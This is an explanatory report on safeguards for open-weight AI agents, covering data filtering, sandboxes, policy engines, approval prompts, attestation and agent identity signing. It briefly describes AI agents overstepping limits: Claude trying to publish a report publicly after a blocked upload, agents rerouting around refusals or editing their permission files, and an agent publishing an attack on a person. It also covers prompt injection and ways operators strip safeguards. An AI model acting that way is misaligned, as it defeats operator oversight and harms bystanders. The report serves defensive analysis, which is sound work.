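If a model never learned something, an attacker has no suppressed capability to restore. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training text for some of them. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

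The team tested the models on a public set of questions about fairly harmless biology, which stands in for the dangerous kind. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices, they did about as badly as guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

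It is less clear that 10,000 steps is enough. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The stand-in questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best where the missing knowledge is scarce and takes an expert to collect.

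Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given that abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

This result is a problem for agents, which routinely search the web and paste what they find into the model's prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. Experts also search their own subject better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge would still be less dangerous with a browser than one that has it, but they know of no direct test on large models.

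The newest work makes filtering look more promising at scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. But these models are small by current standards, and results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

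Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers later improved some of the worrying capabilities by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much protection remained.

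### What researchers have yet to solve

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems in five areas: choosing training data, resisting tampering, testing for it, releasing models in stages, and tracing them after release. TamperBench now gives researchers a common way to compare defences, and Rathi and Radford have partly answered whether filtering works for larger models. Neither addresses the listed problem that matters most for agents, which is how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up. Tracing is also difficult, because common changes to a model, such as compressing it to run on a smaller computer, can make its watermarks undetectable.

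Developers also disclose little about their work on safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, in anything from about a sentence to a dedicated section. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Developers may use methods they don't write about. DeepSeek's new policy should produce more evidence, although ChinaTechNews describes it as requiring tests of a model without its external filters, which is a milder test than retraining the model.

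Another problem on the list is whether filtering can limit a harmful capability that is closely tied to a useful one. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Deception is probably an even harder case.

### Why deception resists filtering

Suppose a mother receives this message: "I've changed my number. Could you pay the plumber today? His account details are below." The same words could be an ordinary request from her daughter or a common fraud by a stranger. The difference is who sent the message and who owns the account, but a data filter can examine only the text. Even if the filter removed every known scam message from the training data, the model would still learn to write this one from millions of honest family messages.

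O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that pathogen knowledge differs from propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or go along with harmful requests, because it is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. Propensities need no precise knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. None of these experiments filtered for deception. Rathi and Radford open with the hope of a model that can write good prose but cannot help with a disinformation campaign. However, their experiments are on medicine, which, unlike persuasion, has its own vocabulary.

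Some frauds do depend on specialised facts, such as how a particular bank checks a caller's identity, and a developer could try to filter those out. But guides to preventing fraud contain many of the same facts, and an agent can look them up. Filtering would also harm honest operators. The parent whose agent reads the school's emails needs a model that can recognise a fake invoice, and a model trained without material about scams would presumably be easier to fool.

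Refusal training at least deals with behaviour directly. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models tested. Its attempts at covert manipulation were also easier to spot. But further training can reverse this sort of propensity. Even a refusal that nobody could remove would work only if the request revealed the operator's purpose. The scam groups in OpenAI's reports asked for translations and scripts. An operator can ask for a polite payment reminder without mentioning that there is no debt, and a model that refused to write any payment reminders would be no use to honest businesses that need them.

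Evidence of intent usually lies in the surrounding circumstances, such as one operator sending 400 reminders to strangers and directing all the payments to a new account. A hosted model's provider may be able to see that pattern, but a downloaded model has only the information its operator supplies. If one agent ran the whole scheme for weeks, some of the evidence would accumulate in its memory files, so a model whose refusal training is intact might detect the scheme and stop. The operator could prevent this by editing those files, dividing the work among several agents, or retraining the model.

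Built-in safeguards are therefore most useful to operators who don't want to remove them, and they can reduce the harm when an agent misunderstands its task or reads a malicious email. They may delay and inconvenience an operator who intends to deceive. Stopping that operator requires someone who can see more of the scheme than the model can and whose controls the operator can't switch off, such as a messaging platform that notices the 400 reminders or a bank that holds the new account.

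## What can controls on the machine that runs the agent enforce?

Because the harness carries out every action the model requests, a control in the harness still works when a stranger has tricked the model or someone has trained away its refusals. Before an action takes effect, a well-equipped harness can limit the agent's permissions, confine it to a sandbox, check the action against a policy and ask a person to approve it. Afterwards, the harness can log the action and let the operator stop the agent or undo some of what it did.

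OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. It attributes most failures to ordinary cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

### Permissions and sandboxes

Restricting an agent's permissions rules out whole kinds of action. An agent without an email tool cannot use one to send the operator's bank statements to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger is. But restrictions also make the agent less useful. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give such an agent, the more interesting and the more dangerous it becomes.

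A permission system also has to protect its own settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can freely edit files in a user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without that rule, an agent could edit its configuration file to give itself wider permissions.

Denying one request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent that a user stops from opening a password file may still pursue other plans that need the password. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish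 the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it.

Passwords need separate protection, because an agent that can read a password can also leak it. NanoClaw, a rival harness, keeps them in a vault that the agent can't read. The agent sends its request to the vault, which checks it against a policy, adds the password and forwards the request. A hijacked agent therefore can't leak the password, though it might still misuse the account.

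A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* describes one with a separate working folder, read-only system files and no network connection. The sandbox's standard tool list also excludes the browser and scheduled jobs. The gateway, OpenClaw's core process, runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", according to the developers' documentation from June 2026, but it should stop an agent from deleting the user's personal files by mistake.

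Operators have a reason to avoid sandboxes, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as safe but high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also do little to prevent harm that an agent does through accounts it is allowed to use. The agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh even though, by its operator's account, it ran on an isolated virtual machine.

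### When each step is harmless but the sequence is not

Suppose a travel agency gives its agent access to the customer file and an email account. The agent can safely read the file to count last month's bookings in one task and email a hotel about parking in another. But if it reads the file and then emails an unfamiliar address, it may be sending out every customer's passport number. Permissions cannot block this sequence while allowing the other two tasks, because the agent needs both tools for its ordinary work.

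Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action in the light of what came before it. They call the record of a task its execution path. Each step on the path has a type, an input and an output, and it may be a call to the language model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent. Before each new step, a program called the policy engine applies the organisation's policies. A policy is a function:

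π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. The shared record matters when no single agent has broken a rule. For example, an agent at a bank may have seen confidential deal data and be about to message another agent that trades shares.

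Say the travel agency rates its customer file 8 out of 10 for sensitivity. When the agent reads the file, the engine records the 8. One of the paper's example policies applies whenever an agent tries to send data outside the organisation, and it returns the highest sensitivity recorded so far divided by the maximum. An outside email after the agent has read the file therefore scores 0.8, while the same email in a task that never touched the file scores 0. Suppose a second policy, which guards against runaway tasks, returns 0.2 because the agent has used a fifth of its permitted steps. The engine combines them into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy:

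v = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.84

The engine then lets the email through, blocks it, or pauses the task to consult a person, depending on thresholds the agency has chosen.

An ordinary permission is a special case of this function that depends only on the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. A written instruction such as "never email customer data" is not a policy in this framework, because it makes bad paths less likely without blocking any.

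An engine that blocked everything would prevent every violation and be useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore set the objective of getting as much value as possible from completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a budget, B:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

In this formula, Σ is a sum over all agents and tasks, u is the value of a task, and v_T is the score at the task's last step. Setting B to 0.1 means tolerating an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment.

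The definition of v_T looks like a mistake, or at least a gap. If the travel agency's agent emails the customer file and then saves a note to disk, the last step is harmless and the example policy gives it a score of 0. Keeping the highest score on the path would fix this. The combining formula also assumes that policies are independent, so two policies that cover the same leak would count it twice. The scores are not yet real probabilities either. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing an engine of this kind, and that engine's scores indicate how serious a concern is but have not been checked against actual violations. The paper reports no experiments.

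Code is a bigger problem, because an agent that can write programs could write one that sends the email itself, and the engine would receive only a request to run a script. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code or running it in a sandbox that reports each operation to the engine. A policy check on a general-purpose agent can therefore be no more reliable than the sandbox.

### Do people read approval requests?

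The travel agency has to send customers' names to hotels every day, so a policy strict enough to catch a theft would also stop many routine bookings. The usual solution is to have a person decide the doubtful cases.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes three ways to handle commands on the operator's machine. In "ask" mode, any command not on an approved list waits for the operator, who can reply through Telegram or Slack. "YOLO" mode has no prompts. In "auto" mode, a second model reviews commands not on the list. It can allow a single low-risk command, and it must refer anything doubtful to a person. An operator who runs a small local model for everyday work can pay for a stronger hosted model just for these reviews.

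Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works only if the person reads the request, and there is little evidence that people do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether they read the prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

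The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result while making the automated check its default. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what we would expect if people stopped reading.

Knowing that agents can cause security or privacy problems does not seem to make people review an agent's actions more closely before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference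 remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each group used agents. The respondents were volunteers who reported their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Ordinary operators of OpenClaw, who mostly know less about shell commands, may well do worse.

User review fails partly because of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user approved actions automatically, sometimes because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

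Users might pay more attention to better-designed approval requests. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They may just be asking for different work, but they are at least reading the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats whether users approve a plan or a step as one of several design choices, along with when to ask and how much to show. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were also less likely to let through destructive commands and access to secrets.

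Speed is a separate problem because an agent can finish a job before anyone has understood its first few steps. Of the surveyed developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that, with five of them, users could not easily step in between giving an instruction and getting the result.

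Automated reviewers can keep pace, but they make mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and after improvements the check still missed 7% of them. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models with the check switched on. This is weak evidence for the check, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks without it; only 0.09% succeeded. An operator with a weaker local model could not count on the same result.

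In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest saving human attention for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, and for those that affect people other than the operator. The parent whose agent watches the school's emails would get no prompt when the agent reads a message, but would get a clear one before it pays for the school trip.

### Logs, stopping and undoing

A log doesn't directly prevent anything, but it helps operators and investigators find out what happened. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reported that OpenClaw 2.0 moved its session records and transcripts into a database. The operator can still read or delete them. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. A detailed log also contains the sensitive data that the other controls are meant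 to protect, so the log needs protection too.

People harmed by an agent usually cannot read its log. Shi and DiFranzo looked at 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described some way of recording actions. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail and could not see undisclosed features, so the counts reflect only what developers and researchers write about. Still, the counts suggest that people who build agents think much more about recording mistakes than about how to repair them.

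Stop buttons are more common. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individual ones.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause problems. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, ask whether an interrupted agent should halt at once or finish its current step. If an agent is moving files by copying and then deleting them, halting between the two leaves duplicates but loses no files. If it has cancelled one flight and not yet booked the replacement, halting at once could be the worse choice. A harness can undo some actions, for example by restoring files from a saved copy of the disk, but it cannot take back a message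 that someone has read.

### How products arrive

These controls work only if they are switched on, and most operators probably keep the default settings. TechSpot reported that the sandbox in OpenClaw 2.0 is off by default. Commands also run on the operator's machine without approval prompts. The developers say this is intentional. They assume one trusted operator on one machine. They have decided not to make "auto" mode the default for now because they want to protect people "without taking away operator choice".

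Version 2.0 improved security in other ways by keeping passwords out of the chat and the model's prompt, and by making a one-time approval expire if the automation it covers starts to behave differently. But the release was meant to bring in beginners, and it left the two strongest protections for them switched off.

Other developers have chosen differently. Docker, a company best known for software that isolates programs from one another, makes an agent that by default runs read-only tools freely and asks the user before running any others. In Claude Code, the user has to enable the sandbox. If the sandbox then can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a user who misses the warning may wrongly believe the commands are sandboxed.

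| Harness | Sandbox | Commands that could change something |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2.0 | Off by default | Run without a prompt |
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | An automated check decides, on most individual and team plans since August 2026 |
| Docker's agent | A separate mode | Wait for approval |
| NanoClaw | On, with one for each agent | Run freely inside the sandbox, though use of sensitive passwords can need approval |

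It is hard to say how typical these four are. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing documented for 9 of their 30 agents. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, and only four companies made substantive comments. A customer can't tell whether a blank entry means that a protection is missing or just not publicly documented.

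### Whom the controls protect

The controls described so far all protect an operator from a faulty or hijacked agent, and sometimes also protect other people, but they don't protect the public from an operator who switches them off.

OpenClaw's documentation treats anyone who can edit the configuration as a trusted operator and describes approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends. Kaptein and colleagues use "enforced" compliance to mean that the agent cannot skip the check, but the organisation that installed the policy engine can still remove it.

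Controls are easy to switch off, and many users do so without ill intent. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point either bypassed all its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Most of these users were trying to get their work done, and a fraudster has a much stronger motive to switch the controls off.

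Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators require certain controls in agents' interfaces, starting with those that developers have little commercial reason to provide, such as a display showing whether the sandbox is still intact. Such a rule could help many honest operators, because the controls would be included when they install the agent. A dishonest operator could avoid them by downloading an older version or deleting the feature from the code.

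### Controls the operator cannot remove

Within a company, someone other than the user can control the agent's settings. For example, Anthropic lets an administrator lock Claude Code's permission mode for the whole organisation. At home, the user is also the administrator, so a control that the user cannot remove would have to depend on something the user cannot change.

The main proposal is attestation, in which a machine provides cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. The policy engine of Kaptein and colleagues includes a simpler check of this kind. When an organisation registers an agent, the engine computes a hash of the agent's definition (a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the definition). It computes the hash again at the start of each task and rejects the agent if the two differ. This would catch an agent that had rewritten its own instructions, but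 not a dishonest operator, who also controls the engine and could make it report any hash.

Hardware attestation avoids this problem by using a secret key that the manufacturer seals inside a chip. As the computer starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before running it and adds the hash to a record in the chip, which software can add to but not rewrite. Suppose a bank wants to know what software is running before it accepts a payment from an agent. It sends the computer a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the record. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The bank then checks the signature and compares the record with the software versions it accepts.

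The basic technology is already widely used. Most recent Windows computers contain a suitable chip, and many banking apps refuse to run on a phone with an altered operating system. Cloud companies rent out machines, some with AI processors, that can attest to the software loaded on them. A business could use one today to show a customer which harness and open-weight model it was running.

Applying this to personal agents is still mostly a proposal, and OpenClaw shows why it would be difficult. Each of its frequent releases has a different hash, and skills and memory files change an agent's behaviour between releases. An unmodified copy would also pass a hash check with its sandbox off, so the evidence would have to cover the settings too. It would be more practical to attest to one small component that rarely changes, such as a vault like NanoClaw's. A bank could issue a payment credential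 that only an approved vault can hold, and the agent could then spend money only within the vault's limits, whatever else the operator changed.

Even that would work only if the bank recognised that it was dealing with an agent. An operator could skip the vault and have an agent log in to the bank's website through an ordinary browser. Staufer and colleagues found that 6 of the 30 agents they examined already look to websites much like a person using Chrome. To close this gap, the bank would have to demand attestation from every visitor, including humans.

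In 2023 Google engineers proposed a way for websites to check the integrity of a visitor's browser and device. Google dropped the plan after critics argued that it would let websites shut out people who used unapproved software. Checks on agent harnesses face the same serious objection. Owners of general-purpose computers can run and modify any program they like, which made a weekend project like OpenClaw possible. If banks and messaging platforms accepted only approved harnesses, whoever kept the list would have great power over competitors and over researchers who modify agents to test them.

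A key that is unique to one computer could also reduce privacy by letting websites recognise the computer's owner across different sites. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove that a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is, but the better these methods hide a chip's identity, the harder it is to exclude a chip that somebody has misused.

Security specialists worry instead that the operator has the chip at home and unlimited time to attack it. In 2018 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. Someone with a stolen key can vouch for any software until the manufacturer revokes the key. A compulsory control also gives attackers a single valuable target, since whoever took over a policy engine could approve actions it was supposed to prevent.

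Some proposals would build limits into AI chips themselves. A chip might report its location, for instance, or stop working unless its owner renewed a licence. These limits might help a government find out who has large numbers of powerful chips, but they are badly suited to stopping an agent from deceiving people. A chip performs the same kinds of calculation for a fraudulent payment reminder as for an honest one. Small models also run on gaming cards that people already own, which a requirement for new chips would not change.

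## Can an agent be traced to a person who answers for it?

An agent identifier is a checkable credential that links an agent to its operator or provider, so that an injured person, or at least a court, has somebody to pursue. A bank that can't tell what software an agent is running might settle for knowing whose agent it is, just as traffic police can't inspect every car but can use a number plate to find the keeper of one that has hit somebody.

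### What an identifier contains

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has developed the idea with several groups of co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of identifiers. The simplest would show the other party only that an agent is involved. A more specific one would identify a particular agent and come with an "agent card", which might list safety test results, past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. Different parties could see different parts of the card. In a payment, for example, the bank might see the operator's name, while the shop would see only that the bank has it.

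An identifier for OpenClaw as a whole would be of little use, because a parent and a fraudster can run the same code. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, like a product's serial number, so that people can attach further information to that copy.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding from certification. Identity binding means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification means vouching for something about the agent itself, such as how it handles sensitive data. Anyone dealing with an agent may need both, since a dishonest owner and a faulty agent are separate risks.

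Both depend on an issuer whom the relying party trusts. Operators can vouch for their own agents, but a shop may be unable to check their claims. Outside certifiers aren't always more reliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and Chan and Wei's group cites evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. For identity, the group suggests an intermediary that keeps the operator's name confidential unless someone has a good reason to ask, much as an internet provider can name a customer in a criminal investigation. Governments could also issue identities, and China is planning digital identities for agents.

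The issuer would also need a way to revoke a credential and rules for when to do so. Those rules are still unsettled, partly because a claim about how an agent will behave can go out of date as the agent keeps running.

### One signed request, step by step

The most developed scheme in use is Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign the requests it sends to websites. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft on 1 September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the details. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

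Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy football boots from an online shop before Friday.

1. **Key.** Whoever signs for the agent creates two linked keys. The private key stays secret and produces signatures. The public key can check those signatures but can't produce them, so the signer publishes it at an address on its own website. For a hosted agent, the signer would be the provider. A parent running OpenClaw at home would need a web address of their own, or a company willing to sign for them.

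2. **Signature.** The agent adds three fields to its request: the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. At a minimum, the signature covers the shop's domain. Anyone who intercepted such a minimal signature could reuse it for any other request to that shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. For an order, the agent should also sign the contents, so that nobody can turn one pair of boots into forty, but the draft leaves this optional.

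3. **Delegation.** The shop also needs evidence that the parent agreed to the purchase. Web Bot Auth doesn't provide any, because its authors left delegation to a separate specification. One solution is a signed mandate, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol of 2025 uses. The parent, or a bank that knows the parent, would sign a statement that the holder of this key may spend up to £50 on boots before Friday, and the agent would attach it to the order.

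4. **Check.** The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key from the stated address and checks the signature. It must also make sure that this key really came from this address. Otherwise a fraudster could sign with their own key, give a well-known company's address, and have the shop attribute the request to that company. If there is a mandate, the shop checks that it names the same key and covers the price.

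5. **Refusal.** If the request is unsigned, the shop can reject it and ask for a signature, and the agent can sign and try again. If the signature is valid but the shop distrusts the signer, it can block that address or limit how many requests it accepts from it.

The shop then knows that someone with a key from a particular address sent the request. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. They also advise against tying a key to an individual human, because websites could use it to track that person. Someone else, such as the agent's provider or the parent's bank, therefore has to keep a record linking the address to the parent.

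The shop can still reliably recognise the same signer next time and block one that has caused trouble. But a blocked signer can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

It also has no proper way to revoke a key. If a thief copies the private key, the owner can remove the matching public key from the website, but each shop will keep accepting the stolen key until its stored copy of the public key expires. In the draft's sample file, that takes a day.

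### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents they examined, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Google's agent now signs some of its requests, though Google calls this experimental and still advises websites to rely mainly on older checks, such as the network address a request comes from. Amazon now signs the browser traffic of agents that customers run on its Bedrock AgentCore service. All customers share one key, so a website can tell that a request came from the service but not which customer sent it. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, supports the protocol.

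Payment companies moved early because they already bear much of the cost of fraud. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on schemes that use the same kind of signature for agent purchases. In September 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that the two card networks were developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with the payments company Ant International. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) covered a new version of Visa's wallet for agents in November. Cards are a promising basis for tracing agents because a bank has normally verified the cardholder's identity. The shop can accept the parent's payment without learning who the parent is, and the bank can identify the parent if something goes wrong.

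The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes identity in the scope of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) considers the initiative useful but argues that even if agents followed it and four other major frameworks, nothing would coordinate the frameworks into a working system.

So far, the adopters are mostly large companies that run agents on their own servers. Investigators could often trace those agents without signatures by asking the company. An agent that a stranger runs on a laptop is harder to trace, and it is signed only if that person chooses to sign.

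### Why an operator might choose to sign

Identifying agents is useful even if some remain anonymous. A bank that refuses unidentified agents protects its own customers even if other banks accept them. A fraudster can still run an anonymous agent, but it will be less useful if it can't open an account or move money. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that banks could admit only agents with identifiers from trusted sources. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that services could reward identified agents with simpler interfaces and higher request limits. Honest operators would then have a practical reason to identify their agents, even if no law required it.

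A shoe shop that turns away unidentified agents may lose sales to a competitor that accepts them, and a fraudulent order costs it little more than a pair of shoes. A bank that accepts them can lose a customer's savings. We should therefore expect banks to be stricter than shops, and most websites to admit almost anyone.

Signing can also disadvantage an honest operator. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) examines how websites can show declared agents different content than they show people. The paper calls agents' current, unverified declarations a liability and verifiable identity the next problem to solve. Attackers could also use identifiers to pick out valuable agents, learn which websites they visit, and plant prompt injections there.

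Some proposals would require less of operators. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents state their identity, the user they represent and their intent in ordinary request headers. This would be easy to introduce because web servers already read such headers. But any program can copy a header, so without a signature or other proof, the headers only help websites deal with agents that fill them in truthfully.

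### How an agent can avoid identification

All of this assumes that the relying party can tell an unidentified agent from a person, which it often can't if the agent uses an ordinary browser. Staufer and colleagues note that one company, BrowserUse, markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human." CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from programs, tend to be unreliable. Most web requests are unsigned, and as Meunier and Major point out, a missing signature isn't evidence that the visitor is a program, a person, or someone trying to hide. A shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away nearly all its human customers.

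Many activities involve no relying party that would ask for identification. An agent can collect personal details about someone like Scott Shambaugh from public web pages without logging in, and it may need only a blog to publish an attack.

Email shows what signatures can and can't do. For many years, mail servers have been able to sign outgoing messages on behalf of their domain, which helps the receiving server detect a message that falsely claims to come from a bank's domain. But a spammer can register a new domain and correctly sign messages from it. The signature also doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the message.

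A determined operator can also use somebody else's identity. A thief with an access token from the Moltbook leak, for example, could have acted as another operator's agent. An operator could also pay someone to register an agent, as criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them. The police could then trace the agent to a real person who knew little about the fraud and had no money to repay the victims. But each new identity takes some money or effort to get, and a bank can close an account after the first complaint. That makes fraud across thousands of accounts harder to run, though it may not stop someone who needs only one.

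A valid credential does not show that an agent is using it. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password. This matters little for accountability, since the credential's owner can answer for a script as well as for an agent.

### Proving that a visitor is human

If websites can't reliably detect agents, they could ask people to prove that they are human. Adler and others proposed personhood credentials for this in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on their phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also generates a different pseudonym for each website and uses the same one every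 time the person returns. The website can therefore limit each person to one account, but neither it nor the issuer can track the person across websites.

Limiting each person to one account would make it much harder to create fake accounts in bulk. Chan and Wei's group mention someone who made millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake Spotify accounts. Under that limit, a fraudster who wanted 400 accounts would need the cooperation of 399 other people, or their stolen credentials.

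A personhood credential shows only that a person once obtained it. The holder can log in and hand control to an agent, or rent the credential to a stranger. A website could ask for fresh proof before each important action, such as a fingerprint scan on the holder's phone, which would at least require the holder to be present. These credentials also protect privacy by hiding the holder's name, which makes them less useful for tracing. A website can still ban the holder's pseudonym, but a fraud victim who wanted to sue for compensation would need another way to learn the holder's name, such as the confidential intermediary in Chan and Wei's proposal.

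The first check is also hard to design. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, issues a credential after scanning a person's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. A scheme based on passports would avoid the scanning but exclude people without one.

### The duty to disclose

A law can also require an agent to disclose that it is an AI. This warns the people it deals with, but doesn't identify the operator.

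California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. The blog post attacking Shambaugh had nothing to do with a sale or an election, so the law would probably not have covered it.

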